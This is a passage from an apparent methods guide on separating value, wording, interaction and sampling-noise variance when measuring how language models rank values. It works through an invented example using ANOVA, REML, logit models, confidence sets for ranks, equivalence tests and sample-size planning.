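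A study with several values can apply the law of total variance twice. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, split the variance of a model's answers into a share due to what the user wants, a share due to how the user phrases it, and a remainder due to variation across repeats of the same prompt. They paraphrased each prompt by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English. Among the five Llama and Gemma models they tested, the larger ones typically had a greater share due to what the user wants, though the gains were uneven and often modest.

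In a value study, the value takes the place of the user's intent. But a three-way split is too coarse for rankings, because its phrasing share combines a rise in all the ratings with changes in the gaps between values.

### Which part can change the order

The crossed model introduced earlier keeps the two apart. It adds up an overall mean, the value's level $\alpha_v$, the main effect of wording $\beta_w$, the value-by-wording interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{vw}$ and sampling noise $\varepsilon_{vwr}$. Subtracting the score of value $u$ from the score of value $v$ under the same wording gives

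$$X_{vwr} - X_{uwr} = (\alpha_v - \alpha_u) + \big[(\alpha\beta)_{vw} - (\alpha\beta)_{uw}\big] + (\varepsilon_{vwr} - \varepsilon_{uwr})$$

The main effect cancels, which is why only the interaction can reorder the values, apart from noise.

An interaction can change the gaps between values without changing their order. If a wording raises all the ratings on a scale that stops at 10, loyalty has more room to rise than honesty, which is rated higher. The gap between them shrinks, but honesty still ranks above loyalty.

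In pairwise studies, the main effect of wording on win rates is zero by construction. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so if every pair comes up equally often, the average win rate is 50% under any wording. The same is true of Bradley-Terry scores, because only the gaps between them matter and the software fixes their average, usually at zero. Finding no main effect of wording in a pairwise study therefore provides no information about the model. The wording component also isn't comparable with that of a rating study, where a general shift in ratings that leaves the ranking unchanged may make up most of the effect.

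A win for one value is a loss for another, so the noise in their win rates isn't independent. With five values, the noise in the interaction is on average a quarter larger than the variance of a single win rate. A researcher who subtracts only the variance of a single win rate will tend to find an interaction where there is none.

### Estimating the components of the example

The classical method compares mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom (the number of deviations that are free to vary). For the invented example, the steps are:

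1. Subtract the overall mean of 6.4 from each value's mean. The deviations are 1.6, 1.1, 0.6, −0.9 and −2.4, and their squares add up to 10.7. Each mean comes from 40 answers, so the sum of squares is 428.
2. Do the same for the wordings. The deviations are −0.2, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.4, and their squares add up to 0.88. Each mean comes from 50 answers, which gives 44.
3. For each cell, subtract the rating that value and wording predict without an interaction. For loyalty under P2, the prediction is 6.4 − 2.4 + 0.8 = 4.8 and the observed mean is 5.6, which leaves 0.8. The 20 squared remainders add up to 2.56, and with ten answers per cell the sum of squares is 25.6.
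4. Add up the squared deviations of single answers from their cell means, which gives 180.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What the mean square estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 428 | 4 | 107.00 | $\sigma^2_e + 10\sigma^2_{vw} + 40\sigma^2_v$ |
| Wording | 44 | 3 | 14.67 | $\sigma^2_e + 10\sigma^2_{vw} + 50\sigma^2_w$ |
| Value by wording | 25.6 | 12 | 2.13 | $\sigma^2_e + 10\sigma^2_{vw}$ |
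| Sampling | 180 | 180 | 1.00 | $\sigma^2_e$ |

The last column shows why the components need a calculation of their own. Even if wording had no effect at all, noise would keep the wordings' means from being identical. Working up from the bottom row removes what each mean square owes to the sources below it:

- Sampling: $\sigma^2_e = 1.00$
- Value by wording: $\sigma^2_{vw} = (2.13 - 1.00)/10 = 0.113$
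- Wording: $\sigma^2_w = (14.67 - 2.13)/50 = 0.25$
- Value: $\sigma^2_v = (107.00 - 2.13)/40 = 2.62$

About 66% of the total variance of a single answer comes from the value, 25% from sampling, 6% from the main effect of wording and 3% from the interaction between value and wording. The split used by Kunievsky and Evans would combine the last two and attribute 9% to wording, although only the 3% from the interaction could affect the order of the values.

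These components also give the earlier noise-corrected agreement, since 2.62/(2.62 + 0.113) = 0.96. The formula omits the main effect of wording because it cancels out of every comparison between values.

To test whether the interaction is more than noise, the researcher divides its mean square by the mean square for sampling. This ratio, F, is 2.13 on 12 and 180 degrees of freedom. If there were no interaction, about 2% of studies would produce a ratio at least this large. So wording affects some values more than others, which the swap between honesty and harm avoidance could not show.

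Most of the interaction comes from the changes of spread noted earlier, not from the swap between honesty and harm avoidance. Compared with the average over wordings, P2 shrinks the gaps between values by about 28% and P4 widens them by about 28%. These changes account for two thirds of the interaction's sum of squares, and the rest is no larger than noise would produce. Honesty's lead over harm avoidance is 0.6, 0.8, −0.2 and 0.8 under the four wordings. A test of that gap alone gives an F of 1.13 on 3 and 180 degrees of freedom, and noise would produce an F at least that high about a third of the time. The example therefore contains good evidence of an interaction but no good evidence that rewording reorders the values.

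The estimates for wording are also imprecise because there are only four wordings. If the effects follow normal distributions, rough 95% intervals are 0.05 to 4.0 for the main effect and 0.01 to 0.48 for the interaction. Collecting a thousand answers per cell would barely narrow the interval for the main effect, since the estimate would still be based on four wordings.

### When noise passes for a wording effect

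The commonest error is to ask each wording once and call the spread of the answers a wording effect. In the example, the variance of one value's answers across wordings would then be, on average,

$$\sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_{vw} + \sigma^2_e = 0.25 + 0.113 + 1.00 = 1.36$$

The true figure is 0.36, so the study would overstate the wording effect almost fourfold. It would overstate the interaction about tenfold, at 1.11 instead of 0.11.

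Averaging several answers reduces this error but doesn't remove it. With ten answers per cell, the variance across wordings is 0.46, of which 0.10 is sampling noise left in the means. Kunievsky and Evans note that their own measure also includes leftover noise, and suggest collecting 20 to 30 responses per prompt or using a model that estimates the noise separately.

Adding more questions doesn't remove the bias either. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows this with MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Wang had 1,000 answers to each problem from each model and treated the results as the truth. Wang then used only five answers per problem to estimate how much the true gap between two models varies from problem to problem. Without a correction for the leftover noise, the estimate was off by about 70% even with 2,000 resampled problems. Every problem adds the same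 bias, so averaging over more problems doesn't reduce it. Subtracting the noise, as in the calculation above, removes the bias.

A study that crosses only values and wordings needs repeated answers in each cell, but a study with more factors needs only one answer per cell if it doesn't have to separate the highest-order interaction from noise. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) crosses 1,000 complaints with 36 personas, two sets of rewrites and six option orders, and only the four-way interaction can't be separated from noise. Hardy and Kim (2026) accept the same limit in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, which crosses classroom transcripts, rating tasks, models and prompts.

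*Same Facts, Different Remedy* also found that differences between the two rewriting models accounted for 47% of the variance within complaints. With only two rewriters, that percentage is a weak guide to what others would produce, but it is a good reason to use more than one model to write a study's paraphrases.

Leaving the interaction out of the analysis causes a different error. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits only main effects for brand, language, provider and prompt, and cautions that its residual contains the interactions as well as repeat noise. In a value study analyzed this way, the part of the wording effect that can reorder values would be counted as sampling noise.

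### Mixed models and negative estimates

The formulas above require the same number of answers in every cell. Refusals and unreadable replies usually make the counts unequal, so researchers fit a mixed model instead. This model estimates each fixed effect, such as the overall mean, as a separate quantity, and treats random effects as draws from a distribution with an unknown variance. Researchers treat wordings as a random effect when they want to generalise beyond the ones tested. Software searches for the variances that make the observed answers most probable.

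Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates these variances because it treats the estimated means as the true ones. To estimate the variance of four numbers, it divides the sum of squared deviations by four, while restricted maximum likelihood (REML) divides by three. In general, REML estimates the variances only from those contrasts between answers that don't depend on the fixed effects. When the data are balanced and no estimate is negative, it gives the same variance components as the mean squares. *Machine individuality* (2026) fits a model of this same crossed form to repeated ratings of words, with language models in place of wordings.

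Estimated variance components can be negative. If loyalty is removed from the example, the interaction's mean square drops to 0.956. The noise is still 1.00, so the estimated interaction is (0.956 − 1.00)/10 = −0.004. A true variance can't be negative, but this estimate is the difference between two noisy figures, so when the true component is zero, the estimate is negative about half the time.

Researchers usually report a negative variance estimate as zero, as *Same Facts, Different Remedy* does with its only one. REML software generally does this automatically. This is harmless in a single study, but someone who averages the interaction variance over 20 models should keep the negative values. Setting them to zero reduces the downward errors but not the upward ones, so the average comes out too high.

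An estimate of zero also doesn't prove that rewording has no effect. With loyalty removed, the data are still compatible with an interaction of about 0.22, twice the estimate for the full table.

### Choices between two values

When a language model chooses between two values, the sampling noise depends on how often it picks each one. If it picks honesty with probability $p$, the variance of a single choice is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. A linear model with one noise component therefore doesn't fit such data well.

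The usual alternative is a logit model, which describes the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. For pairwise choices, it extends the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j \mid w)}{P(j \succ i \mid w)} = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + (\gamma_{iw} - \gamma_{jw})$$

The scores $\theta$ describe the ranking over all wordings, and $\gamma_{iw}$ is the extra advantage that wording $w$ gives to value $i$. The variance of the $\gamma$ terms measures the value-by-wording interaction. The equation has no separate noise term because the probability already determines the noise. To express the components as shares of the total variance, researchers commonly use the variance of the standard logistic distribution, $\pi^2/3$ or about 3.29, as the sampling variance.

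The share of variance attributed to wording depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or log-odds. Raising the log-odds from −0.4 to 0.4 raises the probability from 40% to 60%, but the same increase from 4.0 to 4.8 raises it by only about one percentage point. Wording effects therefore almost disappear on the probability scale for choices where the model strongly favors one option. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance on the MMLU knowledge test in a linear model and 6.1% in a logit model.

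### The split depends on temperature

Temperature divides the logits, so it also divides the log-odds of a choice the model makes in one token. Suppose that at temperature 1 the log-odds of choosing honesty over harm avoidance are +0.4 under one wording and −0.4 under another. At temperature 0.5 they are +0.8 and −0.8, and at 0.2 they are +2 and −2.

The model picks honesty with probability $p$ under the first wording and $1-p$ under the second. Averaged over both wordings, it picks honesty half the time at every temperature, so the total variance is always 0.25. The variance between wordings is $(p - 0.5)^2$, and dividing it by 0.25 gives a wording share of $(2p-1)^2$.

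| Temperature | Honesty chosen, first wording | Honesty chosen, second wording | Share of variance from wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 58% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Every row uses the same model and the same two wordings, but a researcher working at temperature 1 could report that wording hardly matters, while one working at temperature 0 could report that it accounts for all the variance.

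At temperature 0, even a tiny shift in log-odds can reverse every answer, and a large shift can also go unnoticed. If the two wordings gave log-odds of +1.2 and +0.4, the shift would be as large as in the table, but the model would pick honesty every time under both, so the wording effect would not appear in its answers.

The share of variance due to wording means little unless the study states the temperature. Researchers can't directly compare a spread across prompts measured at temperature 0, as in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), with sampling noise measured at a higher temperature. Log-odds are easier to compare because, for one-token answers given without written reasoning, researchers can convert them from one temperature to another by division.

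Wang observed a similar shift in real data, though between sampling and questions rather than sampling and wordings. Wang uses "prediction noise" for the variation among a model's answers to one question, and "data noise" for the variation that comes from which questions were drawn. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer programs, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. For one model's right-or-wrong scores, the total variance depends only on average accuracy, so lowering the temperature without changing the accuracy can only move variance from one part to the other, as in the earlier example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

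Wang found that at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, and about twice as large on MATH500. Wang measured only correctness, so these sizes may not carry over to questions without right answers. Wang also counts prompt formatting, along with sampling, as a possible source of prediction noise. A value study that used the term this way would combine part of the wording effect with sampling noise, which the study is trying to measure separately.

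### Brittlebench and its upper bound

The claim that rewording causes about half of the variation in a model's results comes from Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions in existing tests, including six multiple-choice sets, with changes such as typing errors, merged or split words, extra characters around the prompt, added personas and paraphrases. They recorded whether each model still answered correctly, then divided the variance of these right-or-wrong results into variance between questions and variance within questions. The variance within questions, which they attributed to the prompt, was roughly half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

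Romanou and colleagues describe this share as an upper bound. They ran each altered question only once, so any variation between identical reruns is counted as an effect of the prompt. In their appendix, they split the variance into three terms, for questions, prompts and reruns, but assume the rerun term is negligible because decoding was close to deterministic.

How loose the bound is depends on that assumption. A hypothetical model might ignore wording completely, answering half the questions correctly 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The variance between questions would be 0.09 and the variance from sampling 0.16. With one run per prompt, the method would attribute that 0.16, or 64% of the total, to the prompt, although the true share is zero. Noise on that scale is unlikely at temperature zero, but the instructions for the multiple-choice tests let the models reason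 before answering, and small rounding differences can grow over a long chain of reasoning. Repeating a sample of the prompts would have shown how large the noise was.

Paraphrasing also doesn't seem to cause most of the effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most harmful kind of padding lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points on average, while none of the three kinds of paraphrase lowered it. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 6.5 points to word-level changes and at most 0.4 to paraphrases. GPT-5 was an exception, losing up to 5.7 points to paraphrases. These results are therefore not a good reason to expect half of the variance to come from wording in a value study that rewrites its questions in clean English.

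The analysis nests alterations within questions, which combines an alteration's main effect and the alteration-by-question interaction. An alteration that made every question harder could therefore contribute as much variance as one that made only some questions harder. Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Without reruns of the original prompts, it is unclear how many of those changes rewording caused. The result concerns the order of models, not the order of values within one model.

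### Prompts that are not paraphrases

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, gave 12 language models ten different prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each combination of model and prompt 100 times. An automatic scorer rated the ideas for originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response. They fitted the crossed model by REML, with language models in place of values.

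| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model by prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 36.4% combines the effect of rewording with the effect of changing the request, because most of the ten prompts don't ask for the same thing. One is a plain baseline and five are strategies for getting better answers. Of these five, one tells the model that it is the most creative person on the planet, another tells it to "be bold, be weird, be clever", and a third tells it to avoid generic ideas. These three had the highest average originality scores, between 3.81 and 3.89 compared with 3.49 for the baseline, as we'd expect from a model following instructions to be original.

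Only the remaining four prompts are meant as minor variations: a change of phrasing, a formatting rule, a different order of information and a set of typing errors. Haase and colleagues report that these performed about as well as the baseline. When the variance components are recalculated from the published averages and standard deviations for the baseline and these four prompts alone, the prompt's share of the variance in originality falls from 36% to about 10%, and the interaction's share falls from 12% to about 6%.

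Even that 10% comes mostly from changes of meaning. The new phrasing asks for ideas that "go beyond typical uses", and the reordered prompt asks for surprising ones. Both scored slightly above the baseline. If we keep only the baseline, the formatting rule and the typing errors, the estimate for the prompt's main effect is slightly negative, so effectively zero. The interaction is still about 8%, because the formatting rule lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.21 points and raised GPT-5.2's by 0.15, a difference that the prompts' average effect doesn't show.

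The 10.6% for repeats understates the noise in a single judgment, because each originality score is an average over all the ideas in a response, about 48 of them, and averaging cancels out much of the randomness. The share of noise is probably larger in value studies that record one letter or one number per answer.

Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt's share of the variance in originality. They resampled the responses within each combination of model and prompt but kept the same ten prompts. The interval is narrow because 100 responses per combination give a very precise estimate for those ten prompts. Another ten prompts could give a very different share, as the drop from 36% to 10% within this set suggests.

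## Deciding which parts of the order are stable and how much data that takes

The interval that Haase and colleagues reported covers new responses to their ten prompts, but not a new set of ten prompts. The same distinction applies to a value ranking. In the invented example, the data support the conclusion that honesty ranks above harm avoidance under the wordings in the study, but not that it would also do so under other wordings of the same kind.

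### Fixed and random wordings

Wordings are fixed if the conclusion covers only the ones tested, and random if they stand in for a larger set of possible wordings. A company that checks its model every month with the same four prompts can treat them as fixed. A researcher whose claim about a model's values isn't limited to particular prompts needs to treat the prompts as random. Messing treats prompts as random for this reason, but treats the model and its temperature as fixed because researchers choose them deliberately and there is no natural population of temperatures to draw from.

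Each value's mean in the example comes from 40 answers, ten under each of four wordings. If the wordings are fixed, only sampling noise makes the difference between two means uncertain. With $P$ wordings and $R$ repeats of each, its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2_e}{PR}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 1.00}{40}} = 0.22$$

The 2 is there because each of the two means has its own noise. If the wordings are random, another set of four would also bring different value-by-wording interactions, so their variance has to go in as well:

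$$\text{SE}_{\text{random}} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{vw}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{PR}\right)} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{0.113}{4} + \frac{1.00}{40}\right)} = 0.33$$

Honesty leads harm avoidance by 0.5 on average. If we treat the four wordings as fixed, the 95% interval for that lead is 0.06 to 0.94, so honesty is ahead for these wordings. If we treat them as a random sample of possible wordings, the interval is −0.21 to 1.21, so harm avoidance could be slightly ahead across wordings in general.

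The second interval is wider because both its standard error and its multiplier are larger. For a 95% interval, we multiply the standard error by 1.97 in the fixed case and by 2.18 in the random case. The random multiplier is larger because it depends on an estimate with only 12 degrees of freedom (four from the values times three from the wordings), compared with 180 for the sampling noise. With two wordings, a study would have four degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.78.

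The random calculation also assumes that rewording disturbs every pair of values about equally. A researcher who doubts this can calculate the interval from only the four leads for the pair in question. For honesty over harm avoidance, these are 0.6, 0.8, −0.2 and 0.8, and the interval barely changes (−0.26 to 1.26). For autonomy over loyalty, the interval widens from 0.8–2.2 to 0.4–2.6, because P2 and P4 move loyalty more than the other values.

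When random wordings are treated as fixed, collecting more repeats makes confidence intervals less reliable. Suppose a researcher uses a single wording, with the variances from the example. With 40 repeats, a 95% interval that allows only for sampling noise contains the lead averaged over all wordings about 60% of the time. With 1,000 repeats, it does so about 15% of the time, because the interval shrinks around the lead under that one wording.

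Messing found the same pattern in a simulation of evaluations that use one prompt, one temperature and one model as judge. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 45% of the time with 20 test items and 5% of the time with 2,000. The simulation set the ignored sources of variance to similar sizes to make the effect of each clear. On real data, intervals that ignored these sources contained the target 93% of the time on the MMLU knowledge test, 80% on safety classification and 49% on ratings of political ideology. Intervals that allowed for them reached 93% on all three.

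### Tiers and sets of ranks

Five values make ten comparisons. If all five had the same true mean and the researcher tested every pair at the 5% level, about a quarter of studies would still find at least one difference. Tukey's method lowers that to 5% by asking how large the biggest gap among several equal means is likely to be. For five means and 12 degrees of freedom, the critical value is 4.51, which gives a threshold of

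$$4.51 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.113}{4} + \frac{1.00}{40}} = 1.04$$

Fairness is 1.5 points above autonomy, and autonomy is 1.5 points above loyalty, so both gaps pass. The top three values lie within 1.0 point of each other, so none of the gaps between them passes. The researcher can therefore report three tiers, with honesty, harm avoidance and fairness at the top, then autonomy, then loyalty. Values in the same tier may differ, but the data can't put them in order.

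Honesty's lead of 1.0 over fairness just misses the threshold. The threshold for a single planned comparison would be 0.71, so a researcher could report that honesty ranks higher only if they had registered a prediction about those two values before seeing the table.

The same caution applies to fixed wordings, where the threshold for all ten comparisons is about 0.62. Honesty's lead of 0.5 over harm avoidance is therefore secure for these four wordings only if the researcher planned that comparison in advance. The tiers also overlap at this threshold. Honesty is separated from fairness, but harm avoidance, halfway between them, isn't separated from either, so it belongs to both tiers.

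To handle such overlaps, a confidence set for ranks gives every value a range of positions. A value's best possible rank is one plus the number of values separated from it and above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of values minus the number separated from it and below it.

| Value (invented data) | Mean | Possible ranks for these four wordings | Possible ranks for wordings like them |
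|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 8.0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Harm avoidance | 7.5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Fairness | 7.0 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Autonomy | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Loyalty | 4.0 | 5 | 5 |

Tukey's method limits the chance of any error across all the pairs, so if its assumptions hold, all five ranges in the column will be right in at least 95% of studies.

### Bootstrapping over wordings

Tukey's method needs scores with roughly normal errors, but bootstrapping works with any measure of a ranking, including ranks, top-1 overlap and Bradley-Terry scores. For random wordings, the researcher draws four wordings with replacement from the four in the study, so some may repeat and others may be left out, and keeps all the answers to each drawn wording. The researcher recomputes the ranking, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For fixed wordings,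 the researcher keeps all four wordings and resamples the answers within each one, as Haase and colleagues did.

This method is unreliable when there are few wordings. With four wordings, there are 256 equally likely draws, and honesty leads harm avoidance in 251 of them. The bootstrap interval for honesty's lead is 0.05 to 0.80, which excludes zero, although the interval calculated above from the same four leads was −0.26 to 1.26. Harm avoidance leads only under P3, and honesty's lead disappears only in draws that contain P3 at least three times.

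The bootstrap understates the spread because it can draw only wordings already in the study. Its standard error is $\sqrt{(P-1)/P}$ times as large as it should be, which is 0.87 with four wordings and 0.97 with 20. It also lacks the larger multiplier that the interval above uses to allow for a poorly estimated variance.

A parametric bootstrap can help by simulating whole new studies from the fitted model, with fresh wording effects drawn from a normal distribution, and refitting the model to each one. In Messing's simulations, ordinary intervals for designs with as few as three prompts contained the true value 80% to 90% of the time, and the parametric bootstrap restored coverage to about 95%. The method assumes that wording effects are normally distributed, which nobody can check with three or four wordings.

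### Showing that wording doesn't matter

To claim surface invariance, a researcher has to show that rewording has little effect, and a non-significant difference doesn't do this. Between P1 and P3, honesty's lead over harm avoidance changes from 0.6 to −0.2. This change of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.63 and isn't significant (p = 0.21), but the data are compatible with a change of almost two points. When rewording does have an effect, collecting fewer answers makes a non-significant result more likely, so non-significance may reflect too little data rather than a stable model.

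An equivalence test assumes that the change is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter, and then has to show that the true change lies within it. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out changes below the negative margin and one to rule out changes above the positive margin. Both succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

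Suppose the margin is 0.5 points. The 90% interval for the change from P1 to P3 is −1.85 to 0.25, so the test fails. It also fails for P1 and P4, where the lead changes by only 0.2, because the interval is −0.85 to 1.25. With ten answers for each of the four combinations of value and wording, the interval extends about a point in each direction, so even an observed change of zero would fail. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero, the researcher would need about 137 answers per combination. Collecting more answers to the same prompts is worthwhile here because the claim concerns two particular wordings.

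The margin should depend on how people will use the ranking. If a report relies on a gap of one point between two values, a change of half a point in that gap doesn't reverse their order, so 0.5 is a defensible margin. The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results. A claim about the whole order requires every pair to pass.

With random wordings, a more useful quantity is the share of wordings that would reverse a pair. If the average lead over all wordings is $D$ and the interactions are normal, this share is

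$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-D}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2_{vw}}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.5}{0.476}\right) \approx 0.15$$

This formula excludes sampling noise, so harm avoidance would lead under about one wording in seven no matter how many times each wording was repeated. Adding wordings would make the estimate of honesty's average lead more precise but wouldn't change this proportion. A study with several hundred wordings could establish that honesty leads on average, but the order would still depend on the wording.

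The 15% estimate is very uncertain. The rough 95% interval for the interaction variance was 0.01 to 0.48, which the formula converts to reversal rates from almost zero to about 30%. For autonomy and loyalty, which are 1.5 points apart, the estimate is below 0.1% and the upper end is about 6%. An equivalence claim for a family of wordings would set a maximum, such as reversals in at most 5% of wordings, and show that the upper confidence limit is below it. With four wordings, even autonomy and loyalty narrowly fail that standard. The difference between finding no change and ruling one out also matters for the deployment-context study's significance tests, which the next section examines.

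### Spending a fixed number of calls

The planning formula follows from the crossed model. A value's mean over $P$ wordings and $R$ repeats contains the average of $P$ interactions and the average of $PR$ draws of sampling noise. Averaging divides a variance by the number of independent things averaged, so the error variance of one value's score is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{vw}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{PR}$$

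The main effect of wording cancels in comparisons between values, so it doesn't appear. Extra wordings reduce both terms, while extra repeats reduce only the second. The table shows four ways to divide 40 calls per value between wordings and repeats, using the example's variances.

| Wordings × repeats | From interaction | From sampling | Error variance | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
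| 1 × 40 | 0.113 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.53 |
| 4 × 10 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.053 | 0.33 |
| 20 × 2 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.25 |
| 40 × 1 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.24 |

Sampling noise contributes the same amount in every row, because every row has 40 answers. Most of the reduction in error variance comes from the first few wordings, and going from 20 to 40 makes little difference. With a single wording, the error variance can't fall below 0.113, however many times the researcher repeats the question. Ten answers, one under each of ten wordings, give a slightly lower error variance of 0.111.

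The formula also gives the study size needed to tell which of two particular values ranks higher. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.5 in a single planned comparison requires about 14 wordings with ten repeats each, or 140 answers per value. With two repeats each, it requires about 40 wordings but only 80 answers per value. The gap used here, 0.5, should be the smallest one that matters to the researcher. The gap observed in a small pilot is a poor substitute, particularly if the researcher chose that pair because its gap looked large.

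The same reasoning applies to pairwise studies on the log-odds scale. If a model picks one value with probability $p$, the log-odds estimated from $n$ choices has a sampling variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$, which is $4/n$ for an even split. The interaction term is the variance of $\gamma_{iw} - \gamma_{jw}$ divided by the number of wordings. Each wording has to appear with both option orders, so the number of answers per wording should be even.

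### When a new wording costs extra

On a fixed number of calls, one repeat per wording is always best. But somebody has to write each wording and check that it keeps the meaning, and this can cost far more than an answer from the model. Let $c$ be the cost of preparing a wording, divided by the number of values that share it and measured in answers. Then each wording costs $c + R$ per value, and the error variance for a given budget is smallest when

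$$R^* = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_{vw}}}$$

or one, if the formula gives less than one.

In the example, the sampling variance is 8.8 times the interaction variance. If preparing a wording takes the same resources as collecting 20 answers, and five values share that wording, $c$ is 4 and the best number of repeats is about six. Resources equivalent to 40 answers per value then allow four wordings with six repeats each, for an error variance of 0.070. Five wordings with four repeats each take the same resources and give 0.073, so the exact number of repeats isn't critical. Eight wordings with one repeat each would give 0.139, about twice as much. If human checking raised $c$ to 100, the best number of repeats would be about 30.

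The formula is based on known variances, so it does not include the larger multiplier needed when there are few wordings. When two designs are nearly tied, as they are here, the one with more wordings is better.

A pilot needs at least two answers per cell, even if the main study will use one. With one answer per cell, you can estimate only the sum of the interaction and noise variances (1.113 in the example), and the right design depends on which of them makes up most of it. A main study with one answer per cell still gives a valid standard error for the ranking, because the error variance is that sum divided by the number of wordings.

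Pilots give only rough guidance. In the example, the best number of repeats when $c$ is 4 could be anywhere from three to 20, given the interval for the interaction variance. Messing tested how well a pilot predicts the uncertainty of a larger study by taking 30 of 150 items and three of five prompts from a study of political ideology. The pilot's projection was within 5.8% of the full result for pairwise judgments but 25.5% too low for ratings. It identified the largest source of variance in both cases. The pilot came from the same data as the full study, so a separately collected pilot would probably do somewhat worse.

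Using another model's variances is riskier. When Messing simulated a low-noise model and a high-noise one, projections from the low-noise model to the high-noise one were off by 55% to 59%, and projections in the other direction by 127% to 154%. The recommendation about what data to collect next was still right about nine times out of ten.

### The generalizability coefficient

Studies in psychometrics often summarise a design with the generalizability coefficient:

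$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_v}{\sigma^2_v + \sigma^2_{vw}/P + \sigma^2_e/(PR)}$$

This coefficient is roughly the correlation to expect between the scores from this study and those from a second study with new wordings and new answers. In the example, it is 2.62/(2.62 + 0.053) = 0.98. The study can't order its top three values, even though a coefficient this high would usually count as excellent. Loyalty and autonomy are so far below the rest that they supply most of the variance between values. With the same error variance and only the top three values, the coefficient is about 0.79. A researcher who cares about the top of the ranking should therefore plan the study around the standard error of a difference, not this coefficient.

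A second version, the dependability coefficient, adds $\sigma^2_w/P$ to the denominator. It applies to claims about levels, such as "this model rates honesty above 7.5", where a shift in all the ratings does matter. In the example it is 0.96.

Relative rankings can be reliable even when levels are not. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score texts on 13 constructs. When the seven models' scores were averaged, the generalizability coefficient had a mean of 0.84 across constructs and fell below 0.70 for only one. Averaging gave reliable relative rankings for most constructs but reliable levels for fewer than half. Because the study averaged over models, these figures don't show what averaging over wordings would achieve.

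### Tests of the reasoning outside values

Messing's framework, total evaluation error, applies the same planning method to evaluations of language models in general. Its target is an average score over many test items. Leaving out two terms for temperature, the error variance with $N$ items, $V$ prompts and $R$ repeats is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{NVR}$$

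The main effect of the prompt stays in this formula because a prompt that makes every question easier raises the average score. Messing notes that this effect drops out of comparisons and rankings, as it does from the formula for values.

Messing asked three models 200 MMLU questions under every combination of five prompts and three temperatures, repeating each combination eight times. Differences between questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance, and the interaction of question and model for 20.6%. Differences between repeats accounted for 19.8%, the interaction of question and prompt for 7.6%, and the main effect of the prompt for only 0.5%.

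A simulation compared three ways to use the same budget. Two used a single prompt, with one asking every question three times and the other asking as many questions as possible. The third used the planning formula to choose the numbers of questions, prompts and repeats. The single-prompt strategies stopped improving once they had used all 200 questions. The planned strategy went on to average over more prompts, and its typical error was about half that of standard single-prompt evaluation.

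A source with a small share of the variance can still be the largest remaining error if the design doesn't average over it. Prompts accounted for only 0.5% of the variance, or about 2% for a single model, where the interaction of prompt and model also counts. But averaging over 200 questions divides the question variance by 200 and leaves the prompt variance unchanged. The published variance components imply that a single prompt then contributes five to six times as much error variance as the choice of questions.

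This is good evidence for planning with variance components, but the test conditions were favourable. The test reused one pool of questions and five closely paraphrased prompts written by a language model, and Messing notes that prompt effects were small for two of the three models. The planned design's 95% intervals contained the truth at least 98% of the time, so they were wider than necessary.

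The safety study supports the point about repeats more directly. Three models judged whether 141 responses were safe. Disagreement between judges about particular responses was the largest variance component, at 44%, and prompt wording mattered little. Compared with one prompt and one judge, using three of each without repeats cut the standard error by 49%. Going up to five prompts and eight repeats cost more than 13 times as much and reduced the standard error by only a further 3%. A value study that uses a model to interpret free-text answers may therefore gain more from a second judge than from a fifth wording.

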